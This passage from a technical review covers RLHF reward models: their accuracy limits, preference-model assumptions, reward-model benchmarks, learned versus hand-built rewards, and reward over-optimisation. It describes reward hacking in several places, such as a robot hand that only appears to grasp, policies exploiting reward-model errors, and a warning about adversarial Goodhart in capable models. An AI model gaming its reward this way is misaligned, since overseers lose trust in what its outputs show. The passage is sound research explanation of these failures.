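To test the reward model, the team split the labelers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time, holding out each group once. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6 per cent. The small drop suggests that the models learned more than the quirks of particular labelers. It is weaker evidence of how well they would predict the choices of people outside this pool, who may have quite different preferences.

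No reward model can be right every time when people themselves disagree. How close an accuracy of 72 per cent is to the maximum depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. With 72.6 per cent agreement, if labelers agree completely on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, a perfect model would be right about 73 per cent of the time. If they instead disagree to the same degree on every pair, a model that always picks the majority's choice would be right about 84 per cent of the time. Labeling a sample of pairs several times would show which case is closer to the truth.

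Even a highly accurate reward model can be a poor training target. Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs, and a policy in training can move to outputs unlike any in that set, as Tien and colleagues' robots did. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that these gaps affect how fast a policy learns. For example, a reward model with scores from −1 to 1 might give gibberish −1 and every summary the policy is likely to write between 0.50 and 0.52. Even if the model ranks all of them correctly, the policy gains almost no reward by moving from a poor summary to a good one, so it learns very slowly.

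Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount. The bound grows as the variance shrinks, and a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times larger. A less accurate reward model with more spread can therefore produce faster progress than a perfectly accurate one. The spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work badly for another. Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the results.

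### The assumptions behind a single score

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all judges share one scale of quality and disagree only by chance, but their disagreements are often systematic. Suppose 60 per cent of doctors rank a short summary first, a medium one second and a long one last, while the other 40 per cent rank the medium one first, the long one second and the short one last. The short summary wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. The medium one beats the short one 40 per cent of the time and always beats the long one, so it wins 70 per cent of its comparisons on average. A reward model trained equally on all three pairings gives the medium summary the highest score, although most doctors prefer the short one.

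*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard RLHF combines the views of different judges this way, which amounts to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. The medium summary may well be a sensible compromise, but the designer did not deliberately choose the voting rule that selected it. The rule also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences, since the short summary would win if the majority falsely ranked the medium one last. The paper also proposes reward models that estimate a distribution of scores for each output, which can reveal where judges disagree.

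Giving each output a single score also requires preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, A must beat C 90 per cent of the time. The InstructGPT data can't be used to test transitivity, because a labeler who ranks outputs from best to worst has no way to record a cycle. Cycles can also arise between judges who are each consistent. If three doctors rank three summaries A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The model fits these rankings best by giving all three summaries the same score.

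Most work also assumes that people comparing parts of a task, such as short clips of a robot, prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge by *regret* instead, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the crash comes after it ends, but most people would probably prefer the second.

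The researchers tested the idea on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid. The regret model predicted the choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. With little data, the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than the total-reward model. With more data, both models led to near-optimal policies. The regret model's advantage is modest, and the evidence comes from one small task in which the researchers had taught participants the true reward.

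The total-reward model has another weakness in tasks that can end early. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its goal. A learned reward that is 2 points higher at every step predicts the same preferences between clips of equal length, but the robot now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Preferences generated by regret would distinguish between these two rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the related case where people judge by regret but the designer assumes they judge by total reward. The learned function is then closer to a measure of how good each action is relative to the best one than to a reward.

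These objections are weaker for chatbots. Knox and colleagues show that the two models coincide when both outputs start from the same point and run to the end, and the result of each action doesn't depend on chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, but a single reply in a long conversation does not, because its value depends partly on what the user says next.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

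InstructGPT's reward model was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers still build such *scalar* reward models, but many now use *generative* ones, which write out a judgement in words. Some generative models are fine-tuned to judge, and others are general language models prompted to do so. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, covers all three kinds. It shows each pair of answers to the generative models in both orders, because their verdict can depend on which answer comes first.

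Generative reward models can explain their verdicts, unlike models that output only a scalar score. But a model trained only to pick the right answer may pick it because of length or formatting and then write a plausible justification. To prevent this, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, train a model to first list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or not. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers on each criterion, and gives a verdict. A wrong verdict gets zero reward during training. The reward for a right verdict depends on how well the listed differences and criteria match a reference list, which a larger language model wrote and the team filtered against human labels.

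This reward is partly hand-built and has its own loopholes. A model could write one vague statement that matches several reference items, or list dozens of differences so that some are likely to match. Chen and colleagues therefore count only as many statements as there are reference items, and let each statement match only one item.

The reward model was tested on two benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RM-Bench tests whether a model still picks the better answer when the worse one has a more appealing style.

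| Reward model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | Scalar | 90.4% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | General model with a prompt | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| RightDiff, 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuned to reason first | 86.1% | 76.1% |

Reasoning first seems to help most where superficial cues mislead, but it is not always better. Newer scalar models are also stronger than ArmoRM. Malik and colleagues tested over 100 reward models in 2025, and a scalar model with 8 billion parameters came first with 84.1 per cent, ahead of the general models Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5). General models have improved much since then, so the order may have changed.

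Other designs combine the approaches. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a model writes criteria and an evaluation of each answer, and a scalar reward model reads this text before scoring the answers. *RRC* (2026) converts a generative model's rankings into numerical rewards for reinforcement learning. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scalar score but also trains the same network to predict separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. These ratings supply some of the reasons for a preference that a pair leaves out, but they are harder to collect than pairs.

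Benchmarks have also become harder. In RewardBench 2, built by Malik and colleagues, a reward model must usually pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. One part asks questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the scores of correct answers are closer to each other than to those of wrong answers. Another part tests exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The model with the best overall score got only 66 per cent of these right. A few lines of code can check such instructions perfectly, so a hand-built reward term is the better choice for them.

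Other benchmarks test different weaknesses. JudgeBench, one of five benchmarks used in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), focuses on whether the preferred answer is factually and logically correct. *RMGAP* (2026) checks whether reward models adapt to different users' preferences and whether their rankings stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Accuracy on real users' choices can be much lower than the headline figures. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human verdicts, leaving out ties. A public model agreed with the human verdicts 57 per cent of the time on coding and 71 per cent on mathematics, while a proprietary model agreed 74 per cent of the time on coding and 88 per cent on mathematics.

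Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but they predict less reliably how well it trains a policy. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding, the results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. But when they used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, reward models with scores anywhere between about 50 and 69 led to similar results. Some high-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because they had been built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts.

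Two other studies found similar results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences that differ from person to person, reports a rank correlation of only 0.37 between its scores and results after PPO, and even lower correlations for the two benchmarks used for comparison. Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to apply the highest-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from the same family as their policy, rather than download the reward model itself.

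## Training on the learned reward, and how it compares with a hand-built one

InstructGPT is the best-known policy trained on a reward model, but its experiments did not include a hand-built reward. Evidence on which kind of reward produces better policies comes from other studies, which cover simulated robots, games, summaries and chatbots.

### The InstructGPT objective

Ouyang and colleagues began by training GPT-3 to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This *supervised model* was the starting policy. They then ran PPO on about 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no human labels. The policy received a prompt and wrote one answer, and the reward model scored the whole answer. PPO adjusted the policy to maximise

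average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z).

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The probability of that answer is π(y|x) under the trained policy and π₀(y|x) under the supervised model. The text z comes from GPT-3's original training data. The constants β and γ are weights that the designer sets.

The term multiplied by β is the KL penalty. On average, it equals β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the supervised model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), whose method InstructGPT follows, gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training.

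Suppose a policy can write only two discharge summaries, A and B, and initially writes each half the time. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.1, and β is 0.5.

| Chance of writing A | Average score | KL divergence | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The best policy writes A about 90 per cent of the time. In general, leaving out the γ term, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, it would write A more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A small β therefore makes the policy depend heavily on small differences in score, whether or not they reflect real differences in quality.

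The part multiplied by γ rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had made the model worse than GPT-3 at some other tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The term greatly reduced these declines and hardly changed how much labelers liked the answers.

### The InstructGPT results

In 85 per cent of comparisons, labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3. They still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text, the rate of invented facts was 21 per cent for InstructGPT and 41 per cent for GPT-3.

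Some of this improvement came from imitating good answers, before the reward model was used. Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model is therefore a better measure of what the reward model added. Labelers preferred InstructGPT in about 73 per cent of those comparisons.

None of these baselines learned from a hand-built reward. The closest were two versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, collections of public language tasks, many of which programs can grade. But both models learned by imitating reference answers. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to them 78 and 79 per cent of the time, respectively. The InstructGPT results therefore show that a learned reward improves on prompting and imitation, but not whether it improves on a hand-built one.

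### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues compared learned rewards with hand-built ones on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They trained one policy on the environment's own reward, such as the game score, and another on a reward model, without access to the environment's reward. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, then compared pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per comparison. They made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. In separate runs, a program labelled the pairs according to the environment's reward, which showed how well the method worked with error-free labels.

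With 700 of the program's labels, the learned reward nearly matched the environment's reward on all the robot tasks. With 1,400, it did slightly better than the environment's reward, perhaps because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as the program's. The results on Atari were more mixed.

| Game | Policy trained on the learned reward, compared with one trained on the game's own reward |
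|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with 3,300 program labels |
| Seaquest | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
| Qbert | Close in the end with program labels; never passed the first level with human labels |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially but never caught up |
| Enduro | Better, with human labels |

In the racing game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points it can learn from. The contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy something to learn from earlier. In a task with a four-legged robot, human labels also worked better than the program's labels, because the contractors had been told to prefer robots that stood upright. The environment's reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but that bonus was less useful.

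This design favours the hand-built reward, because Christiano and colleagues measured success by the environment's own reward. They tested how well a policy could learn a known objective from comparisons alone. The method is more useful when no formula exists. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, using less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a two-hour attempt to write a reward for the same trick. The resulting formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and two other quantities. The robot did flip, but "a lot less elegant[ly]". This was the developers' own opinion of a single pair of videos, and they had also supplied the 900 labels, so the comparison is only suggestive.

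In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found that their hand-built rewards for acrobatic drone flight agreed with people about which of two flights was better only 60.7 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They then trained policies from preferences, using several reward networks whose disagreement showed where the learned reward was uncertain. This method reached 88.4 per cent of the performance of a policy trained on the hand-built reward, compared with 55.2 per cent for the standard method. Both scores measure performance by the hand-built reward, which is a poor guide to what people like. Stronger evidence for learning from preferences is that a real 220-gram drone flew a vertical figure of eight learned only from preference feedback.

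### Summaries: a reward model against ROUGE

For written text, the usual formulas compare an output with a reference answer. *ROUGE*, a common measure for summaries, counts how much of the reference's wording appears in the output. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, using each poster's own summary as the reference. Their dataset contains about 65,000 human comparisons.

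They tested this with best-of-n sampling. For each post, they drew n summaries from a supervised model, with n as high as 2,048, and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model. Labelers then compared the chosen summaries with the reference summaries. As n grew, the summaries chosen with ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen with the reward models.

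Best-of-2,048 has a KL divergence of only about 6.6 from the starting policy, while the study's final PPO policies reached 14 and 18, so the comparison covers weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning usually applies. However, in a 2019 study cited by Stiennon and colleagues, Böhm and colleagues trained a policy on a reward learned from ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred that policy's summaries to those of a policy that optimised ROUGE.

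The agreement rates help explain the result. They show how often each measure ranked the labeler's choice higher when both summaries came from the same model.

| Model that wrote the summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary wins | Reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
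| Trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

ROUGE was hardly better than always choosing the longer summary, and on the best model's summaries it was no better than chance. The reward model was also less accurate on those summaries, but so were the labelers, probably because the remaining differences were harder to judge.

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference summaries about 70 per cent of the time. Adjusting for length lowers this to 65 per cent, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policy learned to write them.

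### A word-overlap formula that nearly matched a reward model

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap for chatbots. They used *BLEU*, a machine-translation formula that counts the runs of one to four words an output shares with reference answers and penalises outputs that are too short. On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five references matched users' choices 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1 per cent for always choosing the longer answer.

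Chang and colleagues then trained three language models with GRPO, using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. The scores below are averages over four instruction-following benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitating the references | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
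| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU scored slightly below the reward model on the two Qwen models and slightly above it on Llama. Human judges rated the two methods about equally good, and BLEU could score answers up to 48 times faster. Random rewards gave averages of only 35.3 and 25.8 on the Qwen models, so running GRPO alone does not explain the improvement.

The difference from the earlier result probably lies in the references, since BLEU is no more sophisticated than ROUGE. Chang and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with users about as often as BLEU did when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong language model at the time, wrote the reference. When a model with only 0.5 billion parameters wrote it, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9 per cent, lower than that of always choosing the longer answer. Stiennon and colleagues used references that labelers often liked less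 than the policy's own summaries, and rewarding resemblance to such references pushes a good policy towards worse text.

The success of BLEU is only partly a success for hand-built rewards, because roughly half of the references in the training data came from language models such as ChatGPT, whose developers had used human feedback. BLEU passes some of that human judgement to a new model with little effort, but it does not reward improvements on the reference. Its scores also matched users' judgements poorly on mathematics, where two correct solutions can share few words. Most of the training prompts were writing tasks, on which BLEU does best.

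### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Preference pairs can also show a designer how well a written reward matches an expert's judgement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) for this purpose. A trajectory is one complete run of a policy. The coefficient is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

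where P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank the same way and Q is the number that they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the expert. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

For example, suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so this reward ranks it above a parked car. A sensible expert would rank the parked car higher but agree with the rest of the ranking. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings match on five and differ on one, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

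Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty grid world that Booth and colleagues had studied. They picked the function that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the functions and the "expert" ranking of 12 runs, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it had none of the errors that a real expert might make.

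*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applies the same idea to a racing game. A language model writes many reward functions, and the system trains policies only on those that agree best with stored preferences.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) compared tuning a reward by hand with learning it from preference pairs. They used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight terms. Eleven practitioners set the weights by hand, and six of them could see the coefficient as they worked. The team also learned the weights from 148 pairs that one author had labelled.

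| How the eight weights were set | Landings on the target pad |
|---|---|
| By hand, without the coefficient | 20% |
| By hand, with the coefficient | 63% |
| Learned with the usual loss | 50% |
| Learned with a loss based on the coefficient | 70% |
| The environment's original weights | 100% |

Learning with the new loss clearly beat unguided tuning, but the groups were small and the other differences between the tuned and learned weights are uncertain. The practitioners were also at a disadvantage because they could not train a policy and watch what it did. The original weights, which suited the task well, beat all the others. All five rewards used the same eight hand-built terms, so the preference pairs replaced only the designer's choice of weights.

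Results were much worse when the team learned the whole reward from the pairs. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, they trained neural networks on thousands of pairs derived from human ratings. Policies trained on these networks scored about 1,000 on the environment's reward, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues had nearly matched the results of direct training on the same robot with only 700 labels. A likely reason is that they kept collecting labels as the policy changed, while the later study used a fixed dataset. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, the learned reward captured just part of the objective. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

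The new loss, Soft-TAC, corrects badly misranked pairs much less strongly than the usual loss does. For each pair, it subtracts the total reward of the rejected run from that of the preferred run, multiplies the difference by a constant and applies the function tanh, which levels off at 1 and −1. Suppose the constant is 1 and a reward model ranks a pair the wrong way round by 3 points. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the reward difference then has a size of 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, while that of Soft-TAC has a size of only 0.01. This protects the model from mistaken labels, but the model also learns little from correctly labelled pairs that it badly misranks.

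In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the reward learned with Soft-TAC produced an average lap time of 270.7 seconds, compared with 276.0 for the default reward and 277.7 for the reward learned with the usual loss. But a program had labelled the pairs by lap time, and the only thing learned was the weight on progress along the track, which rose from 1 to 7, so a designer might have found the same improvement by trying a few values.

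### Which tasks favour which reward

A hand-built reward is the better choice when a program can measure the outcome itself and someone has already tested the reward on the task. Agents trained on learned rewards never did as well as those trained on the game score in Space Invaders, or on the original reward weights in Lunar Lander. Human comparisons can still help when success is measurable but rare, as in Enduro, because people give credit for partial progress.

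Learned rewards have the advantage when people can recognise good work but cannot describe it in measurable terms, as with a graceful flip or a useful summary. But the judge must be able to see what matters. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for excessive motor force from the robot tasks because nobody can see force in a video, so if force matters, a hand-written term has to measure it. In another of their experiments, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the image that helped people judge depth.

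Some tasks benefit from both kinds of reward. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Adding a learned term to the environment's reward gave shorter paths and a higher success rate than using the environment's reward alone.

Discharge summaries probably belong in this mixed group. A program can check the layout, but using word overlap to measure accuracy would be dangerous even with an excellent reference, because replacing "stop" with "continue" changes only one word. Reward models can detect such errors. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. But its training labels came from contractors reading short Reddit posts, and a hospital would need doctors to check each summary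 against a patient's record.

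## How a learned reward is over-optimised

A reward model is most reliable on outputs similar to those in its training pairs. Training a policy with reinforcement learning to maximise the model's score gradually moves the policy away from such outputs and towards whatever scores highest. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and stronger optimisation leads the policy to produce more overrated outputs.

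Suppose doctors compare pairs of discharge summaries, and the better summary usually mentions one or two follow-up appointments while the worse one mentions none. The reward model learns to add a little to the score for each appointment. This works well on summaries like the ones the doctors saw. But the score keeps rising with five appointments, or ten, so a policy trained on it learns to list more of them, although no doctor compared such summaries and no patient needs them. Wang and colleagues describe this as strong optimisation pushing the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely cover, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

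The general principle is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

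### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how the true score changes as optimisation gets stronger. Asking people to judge the outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a *gold reward model* in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside 10 per cent of the pairs for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

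The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The gold score then follows

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model, and their values differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it with n up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start, but the team kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

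Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The whole gain has gone at d = α/β, twice as far out. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Outputs drawn (n, approximate) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
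| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Because the curve is flat near the top, drawing 150 outputs per prompt already brings 96 per cent of the largest possible gain. Losing the entire gain would take 200 billion outputs per prompt, far more than anyone would draw. With these values, best-of-n is fairly safe because it is so inefficient.

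Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The slope of its reward curve is α − β log d − β, so the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. Because β is inside the exponential, a small reduction in it has a large effect. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

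Larger reward models had lower values of β, so the policy could be optimised further before the gold score fell, and the score peaked higher. The trend was smooth enough for the team to predict the peak from the reward model's size. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted every size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from slower over-optimisation. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped.

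The size of the policy mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better outputs than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is a little surprising, since the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' simulators were the ones that found the exploits. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger starting policy may only be better at modelling how people write good answers, without putting more pressure on the reward model. They tested only two sizes, too few to settle the question.

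At any given KL divergence, reinforcement learning gained less and over-optimised less than best-of-n. But KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, because a policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward, and all of them add to the divergence. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is less prone to over-optimisation. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

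### The judge in these experiments is a model

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The team drew up to 30,000 answers and kept the one that a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters scored highest.

| Answers drawn | Answer kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
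| 3,000 to 10,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy clearly overrated the tornado. But the gold model also made a mistake, because it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the right answer. (Scores for single prompts jump about like this. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.)

The gold scores therefore measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model, but not how far that model departs from people's preferences. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and add that labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, while InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with each other. Because the proxies and the gold model all use the GPT-3 architecture, they may make the same errors, and a policy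 that exploited a shared error would appear to be improving.

This suggests that over-optimisation against human judgement probably starts earlier than the curves indicate, though how much earlier is unknown. The team saw similar-looking curves in a second setting, in which a language model answers questions with the help of a web browser. The rise and fall in the curves is probably general, but the coefficients are specific to GPT-3 models from 2022.

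### Why simple noise cannot explain the fall

Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Among outputs with proxy score s, the average true score is then

s × variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of error).

If the proxy's errors vary as much as the true scores do, an output with a proxy score of 3 has a true score of 1.5 on average, and one with a proxy score of 4 has a true score of 2. The proxy overstates quality, but further optimisation still helps. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this *regressional* Goodhart, and it affects every imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is usually not the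 best player. This kind of noise reduces the gain from optimisation but never reverses it, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must have made their gold scores fall.

They think the main cause was *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches outputs where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this can happen because the proxy is too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or because the world behaves differently outside the observed range, as wind does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The discharge summary with ten follow-up appointments is an example of a proxy that is too simple. On this reading, α reflects noise and β reflects extremal failures, and larger reward models have a lower β because they extrapolate better. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately.

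Manheim and Garrabrant describe two further types. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the optimiser raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the reason for the correlation. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own aims manipulates the measure. Their example is the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, and people then began breeding cobras for the money. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of them.

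### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can also reverse the gain if their distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Formally, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, suppose the true quality of outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reward model scores every output correctly except for a random one in 10,000, which gets a score of 100.

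| Outputs drawn | Chance that at least one has the false score | Average quality of the output kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Suppose a reward model is accurate except on a few rare responses, which are of average quality but get very high scores. It would do very well on any benchmark, and it also works well under moderate optimisation. With further optimisation, the policy mostly produces those overrated responses.

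El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more general results about such cases. When the true goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, the expected goal rises as selection becomes stricter, then drops sharply to where it would have been with no selection. With exponential errors it levels off, and with normal errors it keeps rising. Their analysis suggests that with power-law errors, even a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 can become counter-productive for choosing fewer than the top 14 per cent of candidates. However, if extremely good outputs are more common than extremely large errors, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the top of the range.

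If a learned reward's errors are independent of output quality, over-optimisation can at worst return expected quality to its starting level, but errors that depend on quality can do much more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a measure whose errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but whose extreme errors are more common among worse outputs. Selecting more and more strongly for high scores on this measure lowers expected quality without limit.

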